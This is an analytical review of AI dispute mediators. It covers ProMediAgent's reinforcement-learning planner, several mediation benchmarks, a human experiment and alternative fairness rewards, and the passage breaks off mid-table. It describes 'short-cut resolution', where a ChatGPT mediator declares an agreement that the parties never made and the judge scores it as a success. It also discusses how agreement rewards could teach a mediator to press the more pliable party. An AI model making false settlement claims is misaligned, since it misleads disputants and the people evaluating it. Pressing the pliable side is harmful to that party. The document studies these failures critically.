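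The researchers sorted a mediator's moves into 11 strategies, most of them from official Chinese manuals. "Perspective-taking" includes reminding one party that the other once helped them in a time of need. "Strategic ambiguity" means playing down who was right, for example by telling a young couple that arguments are normal. Other strategies involve citing the law, praising a party for being reasonable, or bringing in friends and relatives. The list includes "Reaching a Mediation Agreement" but no strategy for ending the mediation without one.

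In ProMediAgent, a small language model called the planner reads the conversation and picks a strategy, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a message that carries it out. The researchers trained only the planner, which first learned to imitate the strategies in about 780 of the rewritten conversations and then practised in 1,000 new ones.

In these practice conversations, language models played the disputants, each with an identity, a situation and a list of claims. After every message from the mediator, the judge model gave one of four verdicts, from "worsened" to "explicitly resolved". The researchers sampled several answers each time and averaged their scores. A conversation ended when the judge found the dispute resolved, and it counted as a failure if it reached 20 turns first. The disputants couldn't leave the conversation, though they could refuse to agree.

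Wei and colleagues don't give values for the four answers. Their design follows *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, which scored the equivalent answers about an emotional-support conversation as −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and counted an average above 0.5 as success. If the mediation judge used the same values and threshold, it could count a dispute as resolved when nine of ten answers were "better" and one was "solved", because the average would be 0.55.

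The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which Lewis and colleagues had also used. It weighted each choice of strategy by the judge's scores from that turn onwards:

*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score at turn *t*, and γ is 0.999, so a score ten turns later still counts for 99% of its value. If a conversation ends in a settlement, an opening question gets almost as much credit as the appeal that made someone concede.

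### More resolutions, but little more movement

To measure how far disputants moved, Wei and colleagues had another model place each party's statements on a four-step scale.

| State | What the party does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Denies any responsibility or problem, refuses to discuss it, or keeps insisting on their own view |
| 1 | Admits some of the facts but won't take full responsibility |
| 2 | Accepts the mediation and argues over details |
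| 3 | Explicitly accepts the resolution |

Mean Attribute Difference (MAD) subtracts each party's first state from their last, averages the differences within each dispute, and then averages across disputes. A score of 1 means parties moved up one step on average.

The next table shows the main results. The last two systems had no training in mediation, although a second model coached the Qwen model in the last row during the conversation.

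| Mediator | Disputes resolved | Average turns | Judge's average final score | Stance change (MAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent, untrained | 68.9% | 12.56 | 0.772 | 0.803 |
| ProMediAgent after imitation | 76.9% | 11.64 | 0.870 | 0.967 |
| ProMediAgent after reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 10.34 | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 85.2% | 10.67 | 0.913 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a coach | 76.7% | 12.06 | 0.915 | 1.086 |

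Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 76.9% to 90.7%, the highest of any system tested. With about 97 test cases, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the tests used the same judging method as the training, so the planner may partly have learned what scores well with that method. Eight experienced human mediators assessed some conversations in the study, but those came from an untrained Qwen model.

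Stance change rose by only 0.022, or one extra step for every 45 parties. Imitation had raised it by 0.164 while adding only 8 percentage points to the success rate. If every party in the newly resolved disputes had moved one step further than before, the measure would have risen by about 0.14. Wei and colleagues attribute the shortfall against the coached Qwen model to the reward, which has no explicit signal about the parties' stance. That is plausible, but they report no margin of error for these scores, and chance could explain a gap as small as the one between 0.967 and 0.989.

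The planner may have learned to close disputes that were already near settlement. Before reinforcement learning, the judge's average final score was 0.870, although only 76.9% of disputes were resolved. Even if every resolved dispute scored 1, the unresolved ones must have averaged at least 0.44, close to the 0.5 for "improved" in the older system. Moving such a dispute from "improved" to "resolved" might require little change from anyone. A mediator could do it properly, by writing down terms that both sides were ready to accept, or falsely, by announcing an agreement they hadn't made.

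The trained mediator doesn't seem to have simply rushed. Its conversations got shorter on average because fewer of them failed. If every failed conversation took the full 20 turns, successful ones averaged 9.1 turns before reinforcement learning and 9.4 after. But the disputes it newly resolved may have been harder and taken longer, which could hide some rushing in the others.

The 2023 system that Wei and colleagues followed used the same kind of planner, but trained it to buy second-hand goods with a reward based on price. Reinforcement learning moved the average result from 23% to 34% of the way from the seller's target price to the buyer's, with failed deals counted as zero. It also lowered the deal rate from 66% to 61%. According to the paper on that system, "reaching a deal cannot be regarded as a success" in bargaining, because the buyer also cares about the price. People in a dispute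 also care about the terms, but ProMediAgent's reward has no equivalent of a price.

### The woman, the dog and the cats

Wei and colleagues report that mediators sometimes reach a superficial agreement without dealing with all the parties' claims, and that the judge counts this as a success. They call this Short-cut Resolution. Their example is a dispute between Mrs Qiu and Mr Li, whose two cats attacked her dog while she was walking it. She picked up the dog and kicked the cats, and they bit and scratched her legs.

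In ProMediAgent's version, Mrs Qiu first asks Mr Li to pay all her medical costs. She later says she can accept partial payment, and he agrees. The mediator announces that Mr Li will pay part of the costs. The conversation takes 14 turns.

The second version takes 12 turns and comes from ChatGPT, prompted to analyse the dispute before choosing a strategy. Mr Li says the cats attacked only after Mrs Qiu kicked at them, and he accepts only partial responsibility. Mrs Qiu says he should be mainly responsible and that she will compromise, but she needs her costs covered fairly. The mediator tells Mr Li that he bears the main responsibility and advises Mrs Qiu to be careful. It then congratulates them on having agreed to compromise, although neither has agreed to any terms.

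Both conversations earned a final score of 1.0. If the mediation reward kept the older system's deduction of 0.1 for each unfinished turn, the conversation that settled nothing would have earned slightly more in total.

Wei and colleagues say shortcuts arise because models exploit the judge to end conversations early. But the ChatGPT mediator in their example had never trained on the judge's scores, so it can't have learned the shortcut from them. It ended the conversation too soon, and the judge accepted its claim that the parties had agreed. Reinforcement learning would strengthen a habit like this if the planner happened to try it, because a false settlement gets the same reward as a real one. The paper doesn't show that this happened, since it gives no count of shortcuts before and after training and uses the trained mediator as the good example.

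ProMediAgent's own settlement also left open how much Mr Li would pay. The mediator's closing statement specifies only that he will pay part of the costs. If treatment cost 1,000 yuan, he could offer 100 and she could ask for 900, and both amounts would be consistent with the agreement.

### A better measure of acceptance

The stance measure does distinguish the two conversations. ProMediAgent's scores 3.0, while ChatGPT's scores 1.5 because Mrs Qiu and Mr Li never fully accepted a resolution. A developer could use the measure to detect a mediator that announces agreements the parties haven't made.

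However, the measure doesn't distinguish between accepting a fair settlement and giving up a good claim. Wei and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but it follows from their definitions. Mrs Qiu's opening request for all her medical costs is in state 0, the lowest, which also covers people who deny any responsibility. Her acceptance of partial payment is in state 3. Her concession therefore counts as three steps of progress, whether or not she was entitled to the full amount.

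The average also does not show which party changed position. The table compares the two published conversations with an invented third, in which Mrs Qiu accepts whatever Mr Li wants and he still denies responsibility.

| Conversation | Mrs Qiu's state | Mr Li's state | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Invented case | 0 to 3 | 0 to 0 | 1.5 |

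On this measure, her complete surrender is worth as much as a conversation in which both moved part of the way.

If developers added stance change to the reward, a mediator would gain less from false announcements. It would also have a reason to keep trying to persuade Mr Li after Mrs Qiu had given in, because her score can't rise above 3. But she might reach state 3 because she is tired of arguing, while he reaches it because the terms suit him. A settlement in which he pays 100 yuan would score as highly as one in which he pays 900, provided both parties accept it, so the mediator would still have no reason to protect the party who is easier to persuade.

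Wei and colleagues validated the measure against the eight human mediators' verdicts on whether disputes had been completed, and found a correlation of 0.74. The estimate is rough, because the reported p-value is what a standard test would give for about 13 data points. Since the verdicts were about completion, the correlation is evidence that stance change tends to accompany settlement, but not that the terms were reasonable.

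### Who gave way?

Wei and colleagues did not measure who conceded, how much, or whether the firmer party got better terms. ProMediAgent therefore provides no direct evidence for or against the prediction that rewarding agreement teaches a mediator to press whichever party is more willing to concede.

ProMediAgent's design would also make that behaviour hard to learn. The planner chooses a strategy, but an untrained model writes the message and decides what to say to whom. The planner could learn to choose "perspective-taking" just after the pliable party has spoken, when the message is likely to be addressed to that party. But a model that learned to write the messages itself could target someone much more directly. So even if ProMediAgent were found to treat both sides alike, that would be little evidence that a mediator whose message-writing model was also trained would do the same.

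The simulated disputants, however, could never leave, which made pressure safer than it would be with people. Their profiles also did not separately list what each party would get without a settlement.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. The researchers already had each party's opening claims and a stance label for each of their statements. They could report the changes in stance for each party separately, and extract the final terms from each conversation to see what the first party to yield gave up. The original casebooks also record the agreements that the real disputants reached. If claimants who gave way early consistently got worse terms from the trained mediator than in the real agreements, but not from the untrained mediator, that would be much better evidence than a success rate.

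### Other systems that come close

Reinforcement learning has produced other "mediators", but most work in games and have different rewards. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents can play on their own or let a mediator act for them for a fixed number of steps. The mediator's reward is the total earned by the agents who opt in. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues train a controller that intervenes when language models play repeated games, and it is also rewarded for the players' welfare. According to IBM Research's summary, the controller did better than never intervening or always intervening, but worse than the best hand-written mediator in one game. Unlike a verdict of "resolved", a total falls when a deal leaves one player worse off and the others no better, though it can still hide an unequal split.

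The closest match to ProMediAgent's design is a counselling system. Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing*, trained a planner to lead sessions in which two simulated participants talk about changing their behaviour. As in ProMediAgent, the planner picks the type of remark and a language model writes it. With all four language models tested, training made the facilitator reflect participants' words back more often, which is good practice in this kind of counselling. As with ProMediAgent, the effect on participants was less reliable, and they spoke significantly more in favour of change with only two of the four models.

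Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, criticise earlier work for treating immediate agreement as the main sign of success. To train their facilitator, language models write a list of rules for it and revise them repeatedly, leaving the underlying model unchanged. A judge model compares the messages that the old and new rules would produce at the same point in a real conversation, and its preferences guide which rules to keep. The facilitator is therefore rewarded for a good intervention at that moment, and no score depends directly on whether the group later agrees.

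The researchers tested the rules with 154 groups of three people. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction than those in earlier groups, whose facilitators had followed expert-written instructions. The facilitator also took about a quarter fewer turns. Because the two sets of groups took part at different stages of the study, other differences between them may have contributed. One task gave participants unequal bargaining power over a pool of real money. The researchers measured success by whether participants agreed on a valid division, a measure that doesn't show how the weakest member fared.

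Other systems use predicted agreement to choose what to say. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, which writes a joint statement for a group that disagrees about a political question. It drafts a set of statements, for example 32, and predicts how much each member would agree with each. A simulated election then selects the statement with the highest combined ranking, and members can criticise it before the system writes a revised version. Because the system looks for wording that people will already accept, it has less opportunity than a conversational mediator to wear anyone down. The winning statement may still suit some members much better than others.

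## How AI mediators are scored and what they do with real disputants

Most AI mediators are general-purpose language models that follow a prompt and have had no training in mediation. Researchers compare them by having them mediate between simulated people and scoring the results. Developers can use these scores to choose a model or a prompt, and could later train on them. In the main benchmarks, a mediator can score well by getting one side to give up its claim, and none of these benchmarks reports which side gave way. The most informative experiment with real people doesn't report this either, but it did find that its AI mediator proposed far more trades than human novices did.

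### Four scoring methods

AgentMediation, the system described in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, replays 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Its mediator proposes terms, hears the parties' objections for up to five rounds and then issues a final proposal. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six role-plays from Harvard Law School's teaching materials, including one about states that share a river during a drought. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) turns real conflicts into 40 scenarios, keeping only those that ended in impasse all three times without a mediator. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) uses 737 hostile threads from Reddit.

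| Benchmark | What it scores | Who judges | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMediation | Acceptance by every party, satisfaction, consensus, risk of a lawsuit | The simulated parties for the first two, a judge model for the others | Kappa of 0.36 for satisfaction, 0.52 for consensus, 0.67 for risk |
| *PROMEDIATE* | Rise in consensus, "intelligence" of the mediator's messages | GPT-4.1 | Same verdict in 91% of consensus comparisons and 90% of intelligence ratings |
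| *SoCRATES* | Consensus on each topic, compared with the same dispute unmediated | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correlation of 0.80 for final outcomes, 0.82 over the whole conversation |
| Li and colleagues | How well a message follows principles written for that thread | Llama-3-8B | None reported |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The 0.36 for satisfaction is low, but the legal experts who rated the same cases had to guess how satisfied somebody else was, and they agreed with each other no better (0.34).

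The figures for *PROMEDIATE* come from an easier test, in which computer science students picked which of two excerpts showed more consensus, or sorted messages into low, medium and high intelligence. When Yun and colleagues applied *PROMEDIATE*'s judging method to their own conversations and compared its scores with ratings on a five-point scale, the correlation was only 0.43 for final outcomes. Yun and colleagues' own judge did better because it rates a topic only at the turns where someone discusses it. The "experts" they compared it with were two graduate students, supervised by a researcher trained in negotiation and diplomacy.

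These checks test whether a judge recognises agreement, tension or a sensible remark. A judge could pass all of them and still give full marks to a deal that one side was worn down into accepting.

### Would a one-sided deal score well?

In *SoCRATES* it would. The judge rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The main measure, consensus gain, is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removed:

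gain = 100 × (*S*<sub>mediated</sub> − *S*<sub>alone</sub>) / (1 − *S*<sub>alone</sub>)

In one scenario, a hospital operator wants to close a loss-making hospital and needs a regulator's approval. They disagree about emergency care, money for neighbouring hospitals, protection for staff, and whether the operator should apologise for cutting services early. Suppose they reach an agreement score of 0.4 on their own, then agree on everything with a mediator's help. The gain is 100 whether each side gives way on two topics or the regulator gives way on all four.

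*PROMEDIATE* has the same weakness. Its judge scores each pair of parties on shared goals, common understanding, acceptance of terms, cooperative tone and shared decision-making, and a party that gives in politely would do well on most of these. The intelligence score instead measures whether each of the mediator's messages deals with misperceptions, emotions, poor reasoning or communication failures, and it has no item on even-handedness.

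The intelligence score also had almost no correlation (0.01) with the change in the trend of consensus after a message. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties reject even good proposals, and that good mediation sometimes exposes a hidden disagreement, which temporarily lowers consensus. If the second explanation is right, a mediator trained on the consensus that follows each message would learn to avoid raising hidden disagreements.

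AgentMediation comes closest to a measure that could expose a one-sided deal, because it asks each simulated party privately how satisfied it is. The prompt describes someone who cooperated mainly to avoid conflict and regrets the result. But the published score averages the parties' answers. On its scale of 0 to 100, one party at "very high" and another at "very low" average 50, the same as two parties at "medium". The average in the standard setting was 54.8, which could result from either pattern.

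The instructions for rating the risk of a lawsuit also list accommodation that suppresses a party's core demands as a sign of medium risk, which is worth 50 points. The judge can't have applied that criterion often, because when every party was told to put the others' interests first, the average risk was 16.8, the lowest of any group and below the 25 points for "low".

The researchers present one case as an example of the system's quality, but it also shows how settlement terms can drift. A farmer named Zhang lost 34 sheep, worth about 50,000 yuan, after his neighbour Jian took them out to graze and they ate treated corn outside a shed belonging to a third villager, Jiang. The mediator first proposed that Jian pay 25,000 yuan and Jiang 15,000, leaving Zhang to bear 10,000. It said this division took account of fault and ability to pay.

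Zhang soon accepted those shares, but the other two didn't. Jiang first offered 1,000 yuan and raised his offer in small steps, pleading poverty each time. The mediator kept asking Zhang to accept a little less from Jiang. In the final proposal, Jian pays 23,500 yuan, Jiang pays 6,500, and Zhang bears 20,000. Zhang had agreed to both payments, but he had last put his own share of the loss at 15%, and the proposal gives him 40%. Nobody pointed out during the bargaining that the percentages no longer added up to 100.

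Compared with the mediator's first proposal, Jiang saved 8,500 yuan and Jian saved 1,500, all at Zhang's expense. Jiang may have been unable to pay more, so this doesn't prove unfair pressure. But if all three accept, the case counts as a success, and the score doesn't reflect Zhang's 10,000 yuan loss. Legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions written by other experts. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human version in five cases and the simulated one in two, and saw no difference in the other 13.

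The mediators in the Reddit study only try to calm a quarrel, so there is no deal to extract. Three large models proposed principles for each thread, a fourth merged them, and people edited the list. The judge then scored each mediator's output out of 10. Of the four methods, this is the only one where someone could simply add a rule against pressuring one side. However, the judge scores the message without considering what the users gave up afterwards, and its scores differ little between mediators. Across twelve models, the averages ranged from 7.81 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 8.41 for two versions of Claude 4.5.

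Li and colleagues also had a model write the users' replies to a mediator's message. They report that mediation made the replies less toxic but hardly changed how argumentative they were. The models wrote longer, harder-to-read messages and asked fewer questions than human mediators in an earlier dataset.

A newer benchmark, *CC-Mediation* (2026), measures how much a person's stance shifts after the mediator addresses them. Models chose the right moment to intervene less than 33% of the time. If a mediator can choose whom to address, a score like this could reward it for choosing whoever shifts most easily.

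### Accommodating and competing disputants

Three of the benchmarks varied the disputants' temperament, using categories from a standard questionnaire about how people handle conflict. Competing disputants put their own interests first, accommodating ones put other people's interests first, and avoiding ones stay away from contentious issues. The table shows the share of disputes that AgentMediation settled, and how much consensus rose in *PROMEDIATE* with and without its more elaborate mediator, which diagnoses the conflict before choosing a strategy.

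| Temperament | Settled, one party like this | Settled, all parties like this | Rise in consensus, no mediator | Rise in consensus, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 82% | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 18.7 | 22.6 |

Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues conclude that their mediator helps most in hard disputes between competing parties. That is true compared with a simpler mediator, which raised consensus by 7.0 points in those disputes. Compared with no mediator, their mediator raised consensus by 3.8 points for both competing and accommodating parties, and lowered it by 4.2 points for avoiding parties. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations without a margin of error, so these differences may be partly noise.

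When every party in AgentMediation was accommodating, 97% of disputes settled, but satisfaction averaged only 53.4. Parties told to compromise settled 99% of the time and averaged 58.7, with almost the same consensus score. The researchers call this "surface-level consensus", in which parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The pattern was much weaker with another model, GLM-4-Plus. The gap in satisfaction shrank to two points, and accommodating parties were slightly more satisfied than parties with no assigned temperament.

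The first column of results is the most relevant to pressing. AgentMediation picked one party at random and made it accommodating, which comes close to pairing a pliable party with an ordinary one. Settlements rose from 82% to 88%, while average satisfaction hardly changed. The paper reports only the average, so it is unclear whether the accommodating party's satisfaction fell as much as the other's rose or neither changed much.

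*SoCRATES* seems to contradict the other two. Its mediators' consensus gain was 14 to 67 points lower with accommodating disputants than in the standard version of the same disputes, and 19 to 64 points lower with competing disputants. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop in both cases. Its gain in the standard version was about 56 points, so its mediation apparently left accommodating parties further apart than they would have been without it.

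Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that one-sided conflicts require a skill the mediators lack, but the scoring formula could also explain it. Accommodating parties probably agree on most things without help, and the formula divides the change in agreement by the disagreement that is left. If they reach 0.90 alone and 0.88 with a mediator, the gain is −20, though agreement has barely changed. The conflicts weren't one-sided either, because the instruction to be accommodating was part of the background that all the parties shared. *PROMEDIATE* also gave the whole group one temperament, so neither benchmark put an accommodating party opposite a competing one, which is where targeted pressure would be most likely to appear.

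*SoCRATES* did include pairs who differed in one trait, with one disputant calm and the other prone to emotional outbursts. Every mediator did worse when both disputants were volatile, and several did as well as usual when both were calm. But volatility is different from firmness, since someone may give in soon after an outburst. None of the benchmarks varied bargaining power while keeping the rest of the dispute the same.

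In *SoCRATES*, the best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the consensus gap. The average across all eight mediators was 25.9%, and it ranged from 41.3% in disputes about purchases to 16.6% in disputes inside organisations. These figures include the versions that Yun and colleagues deliberately made difficult. In the standard versions, the mediators closed between 25% and 56% of the gap. Stronger models might do better, since GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and the researchers didn't test the full GPT-5.4 as a mediator. The two mediators that spoke most often, after nearly a third of the disputants' turns, had the two lowest gains.

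### Real sellers and an AI buyer

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator on people. They recruited 164 Americans online to play the seller in the quarrel over a sports jersey and two hostile reviews, while GPT-4o always played the buyer. They randomly assigned the sellers to an AI mediator, a human mediator with no experience, or no mediator.

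Each seller first divided 100 points among the four issues. On average, sellers gave 39 to refusing the refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own review up and 15 to an apology. The buyer always gave 57 to the refund. A seller who cared mostly about the buyer's review could therefore trade a refund for its removal, while one who cared mostly about the money had less to trade. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

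The AI mediator used two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Both kinds of mediator had much the same instructions. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to intervene if the dispute became heated or stuck, the parties misunderstood each other, one party made unreasonable demands, or someone asked for help.

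| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences in walk-aways could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53), but they are too imprecise to show that mediation makes no difference. A 95% confidence interval for AI mediation compared with none runs from about 25 percentage points fewer walk-aways to 11 more. All three rates are high compared with the original collection of these disputes, where two people played the same quarrel and about a fifth ended without a deal. The AI buyer may therefore have been unusually hard to settle with.

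The AI mediator calmed sellers down, judging by GPT-4.1's ratings of the emotions in their messages. The share classed as anger, fear or sadness fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. That share didn't fall significantly with human mediators, or without a mediator at the points where GPT-5-mini would have stepped in. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated moderately with people's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear and sadness. Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the difference between the three groups was not significant.

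The mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the novices. In one message it offered the parties two packages to choose from. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly and the seller would take down the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and both would post neutral updates. A typical novice only told the parties that both would have to compromise.

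Better trades should raise the parties' combined points, and there is some evidence that they did. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better the AI did relative to the novices, but the effect on combined points was marginal (*p* = 0.056). The effect was significant for the sellers' own points (*p* = 0.04) but not for the buyers'. Because a walk-away counts as zero points, these scores reflect both how good the deals were and how often the parties reached one. Hale and Gratch note that they haven't shown that the trade-offs or the calmer mood caused the gains.

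### Pay, prompts and pressing

The human mediators in this experiment had an incentive close to an agreement reward. They earned no bonus if the parties walked away, $1.50 for any deal, and up to $1.50 more depending on how much of the possible joint value the deal captured. The AI was instead prompted to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

The two groups of mediators differed in pay, in skill and in whether they were human. Any of these could explain why one group proposed more trades, so the result doesn't show that paying for deals makes mediators worse. Paying half the human mediators a fixed fee would test the effect of pay more cleanly. The AI wasn't trained on a reward for agreement, so its behaviour doesn't show what such training would do to it.

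Hale and Gratch also didn't record whom each message was aimed at. The AI suggested changes to people's offers more often than the novices did, but without that record, those suggestions could have been even-handed problem-solving or steady pressure on one side. In the two examples they print, the AI puts its proposals to both parties. In another conversation they print, a human mediator asks only the seller for a concession, suggesting a refund if the buyer returns the jersey. The seller agrees, then loses patience when the buyer won't apologise, and the dispute ends in a walk-away.

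The same group's earlier work has a similar gap. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 observers two interventions in the same dispute, one by GPT-4 and one by a human novice, and 71 thought GPT-4's was more likely to resolve it. The observers had nothing to give up in the dispute themselves. The researchers then collected 98 disputes with human mediators and found that outcomes were better when the mediator acted more as an AI model would have. Easy disputes could produce that result by themselves, because they tend to end well and both a person and a model would mostly stay quiet in them.

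### Exchanging the temperaments

The targeting test suggested earlier, which runs the same dispute twice with the parties' temperaments swapped, can also show how much a party loses by being pliable. Before involving a mediator, the researcher should put a fixed script of appeals to each simulated party and check that the pliable version lowers its minimum further than the other version does. In a comparable check for volatility, Yun and colleagues found that 87% of the time people could tell which of two simulated disputants was meant to be more reactive.

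In the earlier model of parties A and B, a push lowers the pliable party's range by 10 points and the firm party's by 2. The table compares what A would get from the mediator's best proposal in each version.

| What the mediator does | A's share when A is firm | A's share when A is pliable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses nobody | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Presses both equally | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| Presses whoever yields more | 75 | 65 | 10 |

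A's case is equally good in both versions, so the difference in outcome is how much A loses by being pliable. Pressing both parties equally does nearly as much damage as singling out the pliable one, because the same pressure moves that party much further. The terms of the agreement show the harm, but not whether the mediator was targeting anyone.

To test whether a mediator puts more pressure on the more pliable party, the researcher has to compare the mediator's messages, counting how often it asks each party to concede, warns them about the consequences of failing to agree or questions their evidence. The person counting shouldn't know which party is pliable. The conversations diverge once somebody concedes, and a mediator has less reason to press a party that has already given way. To account for this, the researcher can stop both versions of the conversation at the same point, change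 only the lines that reveal who is yielding, and compare the mediator's next message.

If firm parties leave when pressed, the remaining deals are an unrepresentative sample, so a party that ends up without a deal should count as receiving its outside option. Pliable people tend to get worse terms than firm ones even without a mediator, so the useful measure is how much that gap grows when a mediator joins or when training changes the mediator. If a party's share typically varies by 15 points between runs, about 35 runs of each version would detect a 10-point difference four times out of five, which is far fewer than the 4,800 mediated conversations in *SoCRATES*.

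Existing tests already provide much of what researchers need to measure how an agreement affects each party. AgentMediation makes one randomly chosen party accommodating, so a researcher would only need to repeat each dispute with another party in that role and compare the final payments. *SoCRATES* gives every party private priorities that add up to 100 points and a fallback if the talks fail, and its judge records each party's position whenever a topic comes up. A researcher could use those records to calculate who changed position, how many points they lost by it, and whether they would have done better to leave, none of which a success rate alone shows.

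Researchers can't assign a temperament to a real person, but they could still run half of the test with people. The buyer in Hale and Gratch's set-up is a model, so researchers could make it flexible with some human sellers and firm with others, then check whether the mediator asks the seller to concede more when the buyer is firm.

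## Rewards that count what each party gets

The terms of a deal show how much a party loses by giving in easily, so a developer could include those terms in the reward. Suppose the mediator from the earlier example divides 100 between A and B, and each would get 25 without a deal. Although their alternatives are equally good, A's minimum is still somewhere from 50 to 80 and B's somewhere from 10 to 40, so B may accept less than the 25 available without a deal.

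If A gets *x*, A's surplus is *s*<sub>A</sub> = *x* − 25 and B's is *s*<sub>B</sub> = 75 − *x*. The table compares the agreement reward with three rewards based on these surpluses, all of which are 0 if there is no deal. The last two columns show how much the mediator's expected reward rises if it first pushes B, which lowers B's range by 10, or A, which lowers A's range by 2.

| Reward for a deal | Formula | Best proposal (A/B) | Chance of a deal | Gain from pressing B | Gain from pressing A |
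|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 70/30 | 0.44 | 56% | 10% |
| Total surplus | *s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub> | 70/30 | 0.44 | 56% | 10% |
| Product of surpluses | *s*<sub>A</sub> × *s*<sub>B</sub> | 62/38 | 0.37 | 12% | 18% |
| Smaller surplus | min(*s*<sub>A</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>) | 60/40 | 0.33 | 4% | 20% |

Rewarding total surplus doesn't help B here. Any division of the 100 gives the parties a combined 50 more than their outside options, so this reward is just 50 times the agreement reward. It helps when the parties can trade. In the earlier case where B could do A a favour, the agreement reward was the same whether the mediator found the favour or pressed B. The favour adds 10 to the total surplus, so a mediator rewarded for the total would choose finding it over pressing B. If it had time for both, it would still press B as well.

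The mathematician John Nash proposed maximizing the product in bargaining problems. The product is 225 (45 × 5) for a 70/30 split and 525 (35 × 15) for 60/40, so the mediator gives up some chance of a deal for a more balanced split. Rewarding the smaller surplus pushes the mediator further toward balance. Neither reward leads to 50/50, because A would never accept 50, so A still gains from being stubborn.

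The smaller-surplus reward protects B, but it also leads to a quarter fewer agreements. If a failure to agree counts as zero surplus, B's average surplus rises from 2.2 to 5, while A's falls from 20 to 11.7.

The choice of reward affects the mediator's use of pressure more than its proposal. When the reward is the product or the smaller surplus, the mediator does better by pressing A, even though the same push moves B five times as far. At 62/38, B already accepts 93% of the time and A only 40%, so the mediator needs to win A's consent. It could instead press B and offer B less, but that would lower the reward.

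When the reward is the product, small changes can undo this reversal. If a push moved A by only 1 point, the mediator would again do better to press B. Pressing B is also better if the developer uses the square root of the product. The square root ranks completed deals in the same order, but it shrinks the gap between a fair deal and a lopsided one relative to their distance from no deal, which scores zero. The best proposal then becomes 64/36, and pressing B adds 24%, compared with 15% for pressing A.

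### When giving way looks like a weak claim

These calculations use the true outside options. A developer who doesn't know them might estimate them from what each party seems willing to accept, taking A's refusals as evidence of a good alternative and B's flexibility as evidence of a poor one. A's minimum averages 65 and B's averages 25, so the estimate for B is right and the estimate for A is 40 too high. Only 10 now seems to be left to share. The product and the smaller surplus are both highest when that 10 is split equally, so the best proposal is again 70/30.

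The problem gets worse if the developer estimates the outside options after the mediator has applied pressure. Pressure lowers B's average minimum to 15, so there now seems to be 20 to share, and the best proposal is 75/25. The estimated product at the best proposal rises from 25 to 100. Once the better chance of a deal is included, pressing B multiplies the expected reward by more than six, compared with less than 1.6 under a plain agreement reward. A Nash reward with badly estimated outside options would therefore encourage pressure on B more strongly than a plain agreement reward would.

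The developer can avoid this in simulated training, because the developer writes the outside options and the program that calculates the reward can use them even if the mediator never sees them. The developer should also assign outside options independently of temperament. If stubborn disputants usually had better alternatives in training, the mediator could learn to treat stubbornness as a sign of a strong case and do the same with real people.

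With real disputants, someone has to find out what the alternatives are, and the parties may exaggerate if asked. If B claimed an outside option of 35 and the developer believed it, the product reward would favour 58/42. B would gain about 4 points if there was a deal, but the chance of a deal would fall from 0.37 to 0.27. A written offer from someone else, like the dealer's $200 for the bicycle, is easier to check than what a person expects to win in court.

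### A fairness reward that people exploited

In their 2018 experiments, He and colleagues trained negotiators on three different rewards. Some were rewarded for their own price, others for the number of messages in the conversation, and others for fairness, which counted both sides' results by favouring a small gap between their scores. Every agent scored −1 for failing to agree, and practised in 5,000 conversations with a fixed partner that had learned to imitate people.

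The fairness reward gave agents a reason to refuse lopsided deals. For the $275 television with a buyer's target of $192, any price more than about $21 from the midpoint would have scored worse than no deal.

The researchers then had the agents haggle with people. The table shows average scores, for completed deals only, for the agents that chose moves instead of words. A score of 1 means the agent got its target price, and 0 means it got the midpoint.

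| Training | Agent's average score | Deals |
|---|---|---|
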